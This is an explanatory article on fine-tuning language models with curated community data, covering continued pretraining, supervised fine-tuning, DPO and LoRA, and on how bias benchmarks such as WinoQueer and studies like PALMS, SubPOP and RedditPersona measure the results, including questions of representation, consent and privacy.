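# Fine-tuning language models on curated data for individuals and groups, and measuring the result with bias benchmarks such as WinoQueer

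## Language models, fine-tuning and stereotypes: the background

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. One use is to change how a model writes about a group of people. One of the most detailed examples is *WinoQueer* (Felkner, Jang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a test for anti-LGBTQ+ stereotypes in language models. The researchers surveyed 295 LGBTQ+ people about the stereotypes that had harmed them and turned the answers into 45,540 pairs of sentences. The score is the percentage of pairs in which a model rates a stereotype as more likely about an LGBTQ+ group than about straight or cisgender people, so 50 means no overall preference. The researchers then fine-tuned 16 models on news or tweets about LGBTQ+ issues, and the average score fell from about 66 to 57 with the news and to just under 50 with the tweets. These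 drops are hard to interpret. Felkner and colleagues warn that a low score does not show that the stereotypes are absent, and in *WinoQueer-NL*, which used a Dutch version of the test, Beuk and Spanakis (2026) found that an average near 50 concealed scores as high as 97 for transgender identities and as low as 6 for gay ones.

### How a language model scores a sentence

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and very little to "of". To produce text, a program draws a word from that distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The same probabilities can be used to calculate the probability of a sentence that somebody else has written, and tests like WinoQueer rely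 on this.

The probability of a whole sentence is the probability of its first word, times the probability of the second word given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

In an earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) work through an example with a very small model, built from 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant guide in Berkeley, California. This model predicts each word from only the word before it, whereas a modern model uses all the preceding text. For "I want English food", it assigns a probability of 0.25 to a sentence starting with "I", 0.33 to "want" following "I", 0.0011 to "English" following "want", 0.5 to "food" following "English", and 0.68 to the sentence ending after "food". Multiplying these gives the whole sentence a probability of 0.000031.

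Multiplying the probabilities gives a tiny number even for four words, and for a long passage the result would be too small for a computer to store. Programs therefore add the logarithms of the probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities themselves. The five logs here are −1.39, −1.11, −6.81, −0.69 and −0.39, and they add up to −10.39. This sum is the sentence's log-probability, or log-likelihood. The closer it is to zero, the more likely the sentence is.

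Changing one word turns the calculation into a comparison like those in WinoQueer. In the same restaurant model, "Chinese" has a probability of 0.0065 after "want", and "food" has a probability of 0.52 after "Chinese". "I want Chinese food" therefore has a probability of 0.00019 (log probability −8.57), about six times that of "I want English food". The difference comes from the model's word counts, since people in Berkeley asked for Chinese food more often. Jurafsky and Martin suggest that such regularities may be cultural rather than linguistic.

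However, almost the whole gap comes from "Chinese" being more common than "English" in these questions. The next word, "food", is about equally likely in both sentences. Anyone testing what a model associates with a group has to separate those associations from how often the group's name appears. WinoQueer does this by including in the sum only the words that both sentences share, which leaves out the group's name.

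### Masked and autoregressive models

An autoregressive model, such as GPT-2 or the models behind today's chatbots, predicts each word from the words before it. A masked model, of which BERT is the best known, learns to fill gaps in a text from the words on both sides. To create the gaps, the training program picks some of the words (15% for BERT) and hides most of them. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) stress that developers use masked models to label or classify text, not to generate it. Masked models also tend to be much smaller. BERT has about 100 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, while the largest Llama 3 model, which is autoregressive, has 405 billion.

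In the WinoQueer study, Felkner and colleagues fine-tuned 16 models, nine of which are masked models. A stereotype in a masked model would reach people mainly through a sorting or labelling task, and hardly ever as a sentence they read.

A masked language model doesn't predict a sentence from left to right, so it gives no chain of probabilities to multiply into a score for the whole sentence. Salazar and colleagues, in *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019), studied a substitute called the pseudo-log-likelihood. To compute it, a program hides each token (a word or part of a word) in turn, leaving the rest of the sentence visible, and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the correct tokens.

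Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, found a flaw in this method. Models break uncommon words into fragments, or tokens. BERT, for example, splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". When two of the fragments are visible, the third is easy to predict, so uncommon words get much higher scores than they should. Kauf and Ivanova's fix is to hide any later fragments of the same word along with the one being scored. On BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs that tests grammar, this raised the score of one masked model, the smaller RoBERTa, from 85.4 to 86.7. The change is small, but one might have expected none, because the sentences in each pair are so alike. Kauf and Ivanova caution that even with the fix, irrelevant facts such as how many synonyms a word has can shift a score, and they expect the method to work best on closely matched sentences.

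### Pretraining and three kinds of fine-tuning

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, a program runs the model over a very large amount of text, most of it from the web, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next word more likely. The model learns grammar, facts and some arithmetic this way, but also stereotypes. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "The professor said that" followed by "he" in the training text. After enough such sentences, a model may associate professors only with male pronouns.

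Training text is also an uneven sample of the people who write. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), the filters developers use to select "quality" text leave a smaller share written by members of a group and a larger share written about them by ill-informed outsiders. This is one reason to fine-tune a trained model on curated text.

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on new text. A curated dataset is text that somebody has selected, written or filtered to change a model's behaviour in a given direction. Such datasets come in three forms, each used with its own kind of training.

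**Continued pretraining** trains a model further on plain text, using its original word-prediction task and no questions, answers or labels. Felkner and colleagues did this with their news and tweets for nearly all their models. The procedure doesn't mark stereotypes as wrong. It makes the words of the new text more likely in the contexts where they occurred, and any change in the model's stereotypes is a side effect.

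**Supervised fine-tuning** trains a model on example prompts, each paired with the answer the developer wants. The model still learns by predicting words, but training scores only its predictions of the words in the answer. Developers need this step because a model fresh from pretraining only continues the text it is given. Given "Translate to French: The small dog", an early GPT model added that the small dog crossed the road, rather than translating the phrase. The number of examples can be modest. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, puts the number at roughly 13,000 for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, though developers now often use millions.

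**Preference tuning** trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, using a judgement from a person or another model about which answer is better. Training makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, so developers can use it to show a model what to avoid as well as what to imitate. In the older procedure, a separate "reward model" is first trained to predict the judgements, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons. With either method, the people who supply the judgements have considerable influence over what counts as a good answer about a group, and Barolo lists the resulting bias towards their values among the method's limitations.

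Fine-tuning can change every parameter in the model, or it can leave them unchanged and train only an adapter, a small set of added weights. Adapters take less computation to train than the full model and little space to store, so a developer can keep several, each trained on different data, and swap them in as needed.

### Bias, stereotype and harm

Researchers have used the word "bias" for quite different things. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) cites work that found "racial bias" in software that placed African American names near unpleasant words, which is a problem with how a system portrays Black people. It also cites work that used the same term for software that rated tweets in African-American English as more offensive, which is a problem with how a system treats Black authors.

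*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) defines social bias as unequal treatment of social groups, or unequal outcomes for them, that arises from historical and structural differences in power. A stereotype is a negative generalisation about a group that is treated as a fixed trait of its members. The paper gives the association of "Muslim" with "terrorist" as an example.

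The harm can take two forms. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it, or fails to recognise that it exists. Examples include stereotypes, the phrase "both genders", which leaves out non-binary people, and a model repeating a slur about gay men. Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly among groups. A résumé filter that ranked gay applicants lower would do this kind of harm even if it never produced an offensive word.

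Blodgett and colleagues used this distinction to sort 146 papers on bias in language technology. About 16% of the papers gave a vague motive or none. In 32%, they found no apparent ethical concern, and the concern was often how well the system performed. Even papers with a clear motive often failed to explain what behaviour was harmful, to whom and why. Although 21% of the papers named allocational harms among their motives, only four papers proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Many authors justified studying stereotypes by suggesting a later effect on hiring, but did not measure that effect.

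Blodgett and colleagues answer that representational harm needs no such justification. Labels and stereotypes help to maintain social hierarchies, so a system that spreads them does damage even if no one loses a job as a result. They also ask researchers to state their value judgements and to start from the experience of the people affected. Their survey covers papers up to May 2020, more than a third of which deal with word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent word meanings. Four years later, though, Gallegos and colleagues repeat the criticism for large language models.

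The definitions remain unsettled. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, separate what a system does in producing a sentence, such as stereotyping or demeaning someone, from its effect in the world, and locate the harm in the effect. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) finds that this framework defines an "erasing" act but apparently not erasure itself, and offers only speculation about what erasure would then be.

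WinoQueer comes out of this criticism. Felkner and colleagues cite Blodgett and colleagues, and they collected their stereotypes from people whom those stereotypes had hurt, which largely answers "to whom" and "why". But the survey asked about stereotypes that had harmed people in their own lives, not about harm from language models. Linking those stereotypes to a slightly higher log-probability inside BERT takes a further step, and on the view of Corvi and colleagues, the harm would have to occur at that step. The score measures a tendency to represent a group in a certain way, and gives no direct evidence about how a system might allocate jobs, loans or anything else.

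### Two reasons to fine-tune on a group's text

A developer who trains a model on a community's writing may have either of two goals, which are easy to confuse because the data and the procedure can be identical. One is a general model, for everybody's use, that treats the group more fairly. It succeeds when mentioning the group no longer changes the model's output in cases where it shouldn't. The other is a model that deliberately differs from the general one by speaking for the group or to it, for instance in its own dialect or with the opinions its members hold. Barolo refers to this second kind of customisation when he mentions models for an underrepresented language or with a particular behavioural characteristic.

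Two of the fairness standards that Gallegos and colleagues list show the conflict. "Equal social group associations" requires a neutral word w to be equally likely whichever group the text names, so that P(w | group A) = P(w | group B). "Replicated distributions" requires the word's probability, given the group, to match its probability in a reference text. If the group wrote the reference text, the second standard comes close to what a model for the group needs.

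The standards conflict wherever the group's writing differs from everyone else's. One stereotype in the WinoQueer survey is that gay people have family issues. Suppose that gay people do write about rejection by their families more often than straight people do. A model faithful to what gay people write would connect being gay with family rejection, which the equality standard rules out, and it might well score worse on WinoQueer for making that connection.

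Felkner and colleagues wanted a fairer general model, with a target score of 50, though the tweets they used are also the sort of data one would collect to capture a community's voice. The drop in their scores is evidence about one kind of fairness, but not about whether the model now sounds like anyone in the community. A parity score is also not designed to detect whether a model built to speak for a group flattens it into a single type. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* describes how training after pretraining can do this, with the greatest damage to groups that others have long portrayed as all alike.

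## Choosing data to represent a group

The choice of training text decides whom a model learns from, whether the developer wants a fairer general model or one that speaks for a group. Members' own writing shows how they talk, but only about subjects they chose to discuss in public. Writing about the group, such as news coverage, is easy to collect but reflects what journalists found newsworthy. Survey answers show how many people in a known sample hold each opinion, though only on questions a researcher thought to ask. A developer can also commission examples that express chosen values, but these represent whoever chose the values.

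### WinoQueer's tweets and news articles

In a pilot study, *Towards WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2022) predicted that a model trained on what queer people write about themselves would show less bias than one trained on mainstream news about them. They collected two corpora, QueerTwitter, with 2,862,924 tweets, and QueerNews, with 90,495 articles. For the main study a year later, Felkner and colleagues extended the collection period to cover January 2015 to September 2022, and the corpora grew to 4,339,205 tweets and 118,894 articles.

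The researchers first searched for tweets using bill numbers from a website that tracked anti-trans bills in the US, along with hashtags common among the bills' opponents. They then added relevant hashtags that appeared alongside these and searched again. The final list included #KillTheBill, #DontSayGay and #transrightsarehumanrights, plus hashtags for events, such as #stonewall50 and #lesbianvisibilityday. They drew a random sample of the matching tweets for each day.

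These terms select people who argue in public about LGBTQ+ rights, especially trans rights in American legislatures. A lesbian tweeting about her job or a bad date would appear only if she added one of the hashtags. The resulting data is closer to a record of a campaign than to a sample of how LGBTQ+ people write. Campaigners also often quote stereotypes to reject them, and continued pretraining still trains the model on the quoted words.

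Following hashtags from tweet to tweet also brought in unrelated material. In the pilot, the researchers removed #nails, #makeup and #lashes because they weren't specific to the community, and #onlyfans, #sellingcontent and #transporn because they seemed to be mainly advertising. They kept other sexually explicit hashtags because earlier research had warned that filters for "explicit" content often catch ordinary queer conversation and can silence queer communities. *Queer NLP* (Weber, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 86 papers on language technology and LGBTQ+ people, describes the same problem in curated datasets generally, where developers sometimes filter out queer text for fear of offence and chatbots then give shallow answers on queer topics. Trans sex workers who advertise online are also members of the community, and the researchers admit that their own removals may have silenced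 some people too.

Using a hashtag doesn't prove that someone belongs to a group. Felkner and colleagues describe QueerTwitter in one place as tweets about LGBTQ+ topics and in another as tweets written by queer people, but they don't report checking who wrote them. An ally, a reporter or a supporter of a bill could have used a hashtag containing its number. Some of the hashtags aren't specific to LGBTQ+ topics, since British protesters used #KillTheBill against a policing bill in 2021. The researchers accept that the corpus probably contains some spam and irrelevant tweets.

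QueerNews draws on US national coverage in Media Cloud, an open-source news archive. The search terms used for the other corpus found much less there, so the search also included general words such as "gay", "lesbian", "queer", "trans" and "bisexual". The two corpora are almost equal in size, at about 4.1 million sentences each. A technical fault left out all articles from January to May 2022, when Florida passed the law its opponents called "Don't Say Gay".

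QueerNews therefore differs from QueerTwitter in much more than authorship. The tweets are short, informal and mostly about campaigns, while the articles are edited prose on anything that mentions a gay or trans person. Fine-tuning on the tweets lowered WinoQueer scores more than fine-tuning on the news did, and any of these differences could explain why. The researchers interpret the result as support for using the community's own words. Testing that would require tweets on the same subjects from people known to be members of the community and people known not to be.

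The search terms also cover identities within the community unevenly. The news list includes terms for gay, lesbian, queer, trans and bisexual people, but not for asexual, pansexual or nonbinary people, although WinoQueer has separate scores for these groups. Felkner and colleagues did not label the text by identity or balance it, but they suggest doing so.

### Survey answers

Polling organisations take care to find out who is answering, and they weight the answers to match the population. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) describes SubPOP, a dataset built from this kind of polling. It contains 3,362 multiple-choice questions from two US survey programmes and about 70,000 records of how a particular group answered a particular question. One question asks how likely it is that a woman will lose a job or promotion to a man who is no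 better qualified. The matching record for people in the American South gives the share who chose each answer, from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The researchers trained models to reproduce the full distribution of answers, so that disagreement within a group stays in the data.

The error measures how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale of answers, to turn the model's distribution of answers into the real one. Without fine-tuning, the best prompt describing the group gave Llama-2-7B an error of 0.173 on survey questions kept out of training, hardly better than the 0.178 from treating every answer as equally likely. Fine-tuning cut the error to 0.106. A fresh sample drawn from the same human respondents would still be off by 0.031, so fine-tuning removed about half of the error above that level. Across the models tested, it reduced the total error by between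 32% and 46%.

Suh and colleagues also tried Modular Pluralism, which fine-tunes several models on text from different communities and uses another model to combine their outputs. Its error was 0.285, worse than guessing. They argue that community text over-represents some people and misses many groups. I expect this explains part of the result, but the comparison is a little unfair because Modular Pluralism was originally evaluated only on predicting a group's most popular answer.

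Survey answers also contain very little language. A model can learn that most of a group chose "somewhat likely" without learning how anyone in it talks or behaves. *From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training a separate adapter for each of ten cultures on answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll, and having every adapter judge whether texts from each culture were offensive. If the training had captured real differences, the Korean adapter, for example, should do best on Korean texts. The paper's measure divides each adapter's result on its own culture by the best result any adapter achieved on that culture, then averages over the cultures. A score of 1.0 means that, for every culture, its own adapter achieved the best result.

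A Llama model fine-tuned on survey answers alone scored 0.76, and the adapters did hardly any better on their own cultures. Adding NormAd, a collection of everyday situations that illustrate social norms, raised the score to 0.89, but two other models improved by only 0.02. Adding Wikipedia articles about each culture helped Llama slightly and made the other two worse. According to the paper's abstract, both kinds of text gave a consistent improvement, but these figures support that only for the everyday situations.

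### PALMS: examples written to express values

The idea of using a very small set of purpose-written examples goes back to OpenAI in 2021, when Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3 on 80 question-and-answer pairs in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. The dataset took up about 120 kilobytes, roughly a five-millionth of the text used to train GPT-3. According to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), the work grew out of a customer's request for a model that behaved respectfully.

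Solaiman and Dennison listed sensitive topics, grouped them into eight categories and wrote a position for each. They based the positions largely on US law, international human rights law and Western movements for equality. Under the health position, for instance, the model should not diagnose or prescribe, partly because practising medicine requires a licence. For the position on beauty, which has no such legal basis, they reasoned that promoting one standard could reinforce unhealthy or imperialist ideals.

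The first seventy questions were on broad subjects such as history, science and government policy, including "Why doesn't San Francisco build more housing?" After a first round of testing, the researchers added ten sensitive questions in categories where the model had done badly, such as "What makes a person beautiful?" A professional writer wrote answers of 40 to 340 words, following outlines for the ten added questions. In an earlier attempt, one of the researchers had written the answers, and the model's output was worse and seemed more biased.

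They fine-tuned eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and tested each with 40 new questions, five per category. Three people rated every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the position, without knowing which model had produced it. The average ratings for the largest model were:

| Category | Position, in short | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse and violence | Oppose it; encourage people at risk to seek help | 2.86 | 3.93 |
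| Health | Do not diagnose or prescribe | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Human characteristics | Treat beauty and likeability as subjective | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Injustice and inequality | Oppose injustice and harmful stereotypes | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Politics | Stay nonpartisan unless rights or law are at stake | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | Oppose breaches of consent or trust | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Sexual activity | Oppose illegal or non-consensual acts | 2.98 | 3.40 |
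| Terrorism | Oppose it, including white supremacy | 3.26 | 3.47 |

When asked how to treat cancer, the original model recommended a diet and disparaged oncologists, while the fine-tuned one advised seeing a doctor. Only six of the 40 test questions resembled anything in the fine-tuning data, so the model had generalised. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that it drew on similar text from its original training. An automatic toxicity score also fell, and the improvement was greatest in the largest models. On most tests of general ability, such as arithmetic and trivia, the largest model scored within one percentage point of its result before fine-tuning.

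Associations with particular groups changed less consistently. For the prompt "Muslims are", the largest model's most distinctive word changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual" after fine-tuning, and a smaller fine-tuned model still produced "Terrorism".

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the values. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned the same models on 100 passages from books and encyclopedia articles, and the toxicity scores of these models fell between those of the original and the values-trained models. But the passages weren't answers to questions, so some of the benefit may have come from training on 80 calm, careful answers, whatever their subject. Training on the 70 broad questions alone would have helped separate the two effects.

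The ratings also do not show whether the values were right. Two OpenAI researchers chose the positions, and the raters, 74% of whom were white, judged answers against a guide to those positions. A high rating for an answer to the test question "Should two men be allowed to marry?" would show that it agreed with the guide, whatever gay men thought of it. Solaiman and Dennison acknowledge this, writing that members of marginalised communities must inform positions that affect them, and OpenAI listed whom to consult as one of its unanswered questions.

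Later datasets of this kind were larger and relied less on a single writer. In 2022, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by hired labellers, as a step in building InstructGPT. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) used 594 short descriptions of how a person might act on one of ten basic values, such as security or tradition, and tested whether the training affected behaviour as well as survey answers.

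*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) used existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of commissioning new ones. A language model labelled the values expressed in each answer, and the researchers picked 15 values that each had at least 500 pairs in which only one answer expressed the value. This is much cheaper than hiring a writer, but the data depend on the model's labels, which the researchers checked against human annotators and stronger models.

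### Deciding who belongs to a community

Anyone who collects members' writing has to decide where the community begins and ends. Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026), in *RedditPersona*, tested how much that decision matters. They gathered about 16 million comments from 112 subreddits, Reddit's topic forums, on subjects related to well-being in cities. They then divided the same 301,429 users into communities in five ways:

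- by the subreddit where each user was most active
- by overlap in the subreddits that users took part in
- by similarity in what users wrote about
- by a blend of overlap and similarity
- by who replied to whom

For each method, they trained one adapter on the ten largest communities, with an instruction naming the community to write as. To test whether the generated text differed between communities, they trained a simple classifier to guess the community from the text. Random guessing would score about 0.1. They also scored how closely the generated text as a whole resembled real comments, with higher scores meaning a closer resemblance.

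| Users grouped by | Overlap with subreddit grouping | Community recognisable | Resemblance to real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subreddit | (reference) | 0.262 | 0.079 |
| Shared subreddits | 0.586 | 0.239 | 0.105 |
| Blend | 0.522 | 0.224 | 0.157 |
| Replies | 0.327 | 0.167 | 0.164 |
| Similar writing | 0.319 | 0.132 | 0.205 |

The more recognisable the communities were, the less the generated text resembled real Reddit text. This may be because the model exaggerates whatever sets a community apart, though Ghaffari and colleagues did not test that explanation. Subreddits also differ in topic, so the classifier may have recognised a cycling forum by its mentions of bicycles rather than by a shared writing style. Text from an adapter trained on everyone's data together, without separating communities, resembled real text most closely (0.239), but that figure comes from a much smaller sample.

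None of the five groupings corresponds to an identity. For example, some people who post in a forum for gay men are neither gay nor men. Even if a forum has its own values, a model may not learn them. *VASTU* (2026) compared models trained on pooled data with models trained separately on 15 communities, and reports that language models struggle to recognise what online communities value.

### Whether a group has one voice

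Training one model to represent a group assumes that its members have enough in common for the model to learn. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people, who judged texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and sentiment. The researchers trained a Llama model to predict each person's ratings. Adding the person's age, gender, race and education to the input improved the predictions, but adding an arbitrary ID number for each person improved them much more. Once the model had the ID, the demographic details added almost nothing.

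Demographic details gave the model no meaningful advantage over the text alone when it was tested on people who were not in its training data. Most of the earlier gain had come from people with a unique combination of attributes. For them, a description such as "a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a degree" worked as another ID number, so the model had learned the habits of individuals.

This can be true even though Suh and colleagues' models predicted the opinions of groups left out of training. Those models predicted how a group's answers would be distributed, and a group can differ from the rest of the population on average while its members disagree so much that knowing someone belongs to it barely helps predict their opinions. A model that gave every member of such a group the average opinion would misrepresent most of them.

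The result may not apply to LGBTQ+ people. The data did not include sexual orientation, and Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that identity matters most when the text is about the rater's own group, as when LGBTQ+ people judge homophobic content, which is the kind of content WinoQueer covers.

Disagreement within the group also varies over time and between places. Weber and colleagues cite "transvestite", once an inoffensive or clinical term, which has since gained negative associations. They argue that representing queerness properly would require constant rewriting by the people concerned. QueerTwitter ends in September 2022, so a model trained on it keeps the vocabulary of the period it covers.

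Even a corpus written entirely by members of a group represents some members far more than others. QueerTwitter samples tweets rather than people, so someone who posted a hashtag a hundred times had a hundred times as many chances to be included as someone who posted it once. People who weren't out, or who avoided Twitter because of abuse, had no chance of being included. RedditPersona also excludes anyone who made fewer than ten comments or was active in only one subreddit. A developer could limit how many posts each author contributes, but the corpus would still leave out people who never post.

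### Consent and privacy

The WinoQueer study treated survey respondents and Twitter users very differently. Survey respondents read a consent form explaining that the researchers would publish short excerpts in a benchmark, and they could skip questions or stop at any time. For the 4.3 million tweets, Felkner and colleagues cite compliance with Twitter's terms of service and the removal of personally identifying information. The people who tweeted had agreed to those terms, but that is much less than agreeing to help train a language model to represent them.

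Removing names reduces the risk, but people can still identify the author of a distinctive post by searching for its text. Ghaffari and colleagues provide a tool for RedditPersona that replaces usernames with codes and deletes links and personal names, but developers have to turn it on. Saha, De Choudhury and colleagues built a dataset from subreddits related to sexual and gender minorities, labelled for signs of minority stress, the strain of living with stigma. They restrict access instead, making one version public and requiring researchers to request the fuller one.

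Privacy also conflicts with representation. To balance a corpus between, say, asexual and bisexual authors, a developer has to know which authors are which, and a list of people's sexual orientations could be used to harm them. Weber and colleagues describe this problem for recorded speech. Few speech datasets identify queer speakers, which makes it hard to test whether a system works for them, but publishing that information would put the speakers at risk. Asking for volunteers avoids some of the danger, but the data then comes only from people willing to be identified.

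Community involvement could settle some of these questions, but it is rare. Weber and colleagues found that very few of the 86 papers included queer people in developing or evaluating their methods. They name WinoQueer as one of the exceptions because of its survey. They recommend that communities run their own data collection, as speakers of some smaller languages have done. They also point out that some people don't want a system to classify or represent them at all, however well it does so. Those people can decline a survey, but nobody asked the people whose old tweets were collected into a corpus.

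## How training on group data changes a model

After a developer chooses the text, a training program computes a loss, a number that falls as the model fits the training data better, and repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to lower it. Continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning use different losses, so the same group's words can change a model in different ways.

### The three training objectives

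Continued pretraining minimises the negative log-probability of the community's text:

L = −[log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)]

This is the sum from the restaurant example with its sign reversed. For a masked model, the sum covers only the hidden words. *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) found that a second round of pretraining on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news or reviews made models better at classifying text from the same field. The goal was to adapt models to a subject, but the procedure is the same for a community's writing.

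Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss but counts only the words of the answer y, given the prompt x:

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

If the prompt is a forum question and the answer is a member's reply, the model learns to reply as members do.

Survey data allows a variant. For SubPOP, Suh and colleagues had the share of each group that chose each answer, and they minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence between those shares and the model's probabilities:

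L = Σ h(a) log [h(a) / p(a)]

Here h(a) is the share of people who chose answer a, p(a) is the model's probability for it, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The loss is zero only when the two distributions match, and it is largest when the model gives almost no probability to an answer that many people chose. If 60% of a group chooses "agree" and 40% chooses "disagree", the loss is lowest when the model gives "agree" a probability of 0.6. Training only on the most common answer pushes that probability towards 1 and the probability of "disagree" towards 0.

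Preference tuning needs pairs of answers. The DPO loss for one pair is:

L = −log σ( β [ log π(y₊ | x)/π₀(y₊ | x) − log π(y₋ | x)/π₀(y₋ | x) ] )

- x is the prompt, y₊ the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one.
- π is the model in training, and π₀ is a frozen copy of it from before training, called the reference model.
- Each log ratio measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began.
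- β controls how far the model moves from the reference. With a large β, a small change in the ratios is enough to make the loss low.
- σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that a judge would prefer y₊.

Before training, both log ratios are zero, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the difference between the log ratios becomes 1.39. With a β of 0.1, σ then gives 0.53 and the loss falls to 0.63. The loss depends only on this difference, so it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less likely, provided the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor.

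*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out why this works without a separate reward model. The older procedure looks for a model that earns a high reward r without straying far from the reference, and that problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π/π₀) + β log Z(x). Subtracting one answer's reward from the other's cancels the Z term, which depends only on the prompt, and leaves the expression inside σ. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reports results similar to or better than those of the older procedure.

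A developer can apply DPO to groups by taking the preference pairs from a survey. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) builds on a method that matches two people from contrasting backgrounds who answered the same question differently. The prompt describes one of them, whose answer is the preferred one, and the other person's answer is the rejected one.

### One training step, worked through

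The sentence "Trans rights are human rights" was one of the hashtags Felkner and colleagues used to collect QueerTwitter. Suppose a tiny model allows only three words after "Trans rights are", and gives "important" a probability of 0.60, "human" 0.20 and "controversial" 0.20. The loss on "human" is −log 0.20, or 1.61.

A model computes these probabilities by giving each word a score, raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. One training step raises the score of the word that occurred by s(1 − p), where s is the step size and p is the word's current probability. It lowers the score of every other word by s times that word's probability. With a step size of 0.5, the score of "human" rises by 0.40, while "important" falls by 0.30 and "controversial" by 0.10. The probability of "human" rises to 0.32, which lowers the loss to 1.13. If the other words in the sentence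 keep their probabilities, the whole sentence becomes about 1.6 times as likely.

Other sentences change too, because they depend on the same parameters. A model represents each opening as a list of numbers, and in this simple case the change carries over in proportion to how similar two lists are. If all three openings below start with the same probabilities, one step on the first gives:

| Opening | Similarity to the first | "human" before | "human" after | "controversial" before | "controversial" after |
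|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trans rights are | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gay rights are | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Water rights are | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Training on a sentence about trans rights also changed the model's predictions about gay rights and, slightly, about water rights. But the probability of "controversial" hardly changed. Almost all the probability that "human" gained came from "important", an equally positive word that was more common. Training on a community's affirming sentences can therefore leave a hostile word about as likely as before.

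Training on a preference pair directly lowers the score of the hostile word. If "human" is the preferred answer and "controversial" the rejected one, the DPO step raises the score of "human", lowers that of "controversial" by the same amount and leaves that of "important" unchanged. Changing the two scores by 0.40 each raises the probability of "human" to 0.29 and lowers that of "controversial" to 0.13. However, someone has to decide which words to reject.

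### Adapters and why they are cheap

Most of the recent experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, to make these changes. A language model consists largely of matrices, grids of numbers that transform a list of inputs into a list of outputs. LoRA leaves each original matrix W fixed and adds the product of two much smaller ones:

W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 parameters. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 8 as an example of the inner dimension, called the rank. B then has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, for a total of 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 parameters, about 0.4% of the number in W. The low rank limits the adapter to adjusting the layer in only eight independent directions.

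Training also needs memory for running averages of how each trainable parameter has been changing, so having fewer trainable parameters saves memory as well as storage. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports that it cut the number of trainable parameters in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed for training by a factor of three. A developer can add BA into W before use, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

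Adapters are small enough that training one per group is practical. Eleven adapters for the matrix above would add about 4% to its size, whereas eleven fully fine-tuned models would need eleven complete copies of it.

### Do tuned models take on a group's views?

A lower loss shows that a model predicts a community's text better, but not that it shares the community's opinions. In RedditPersona, Ghaffari and colleagues found that adapters trained with community labels lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 16% to 34%. But an adapter trained on everyone's comments without community labels lowered it by 22%, so much of the gain may have come from learning how people write on Reddit in general.

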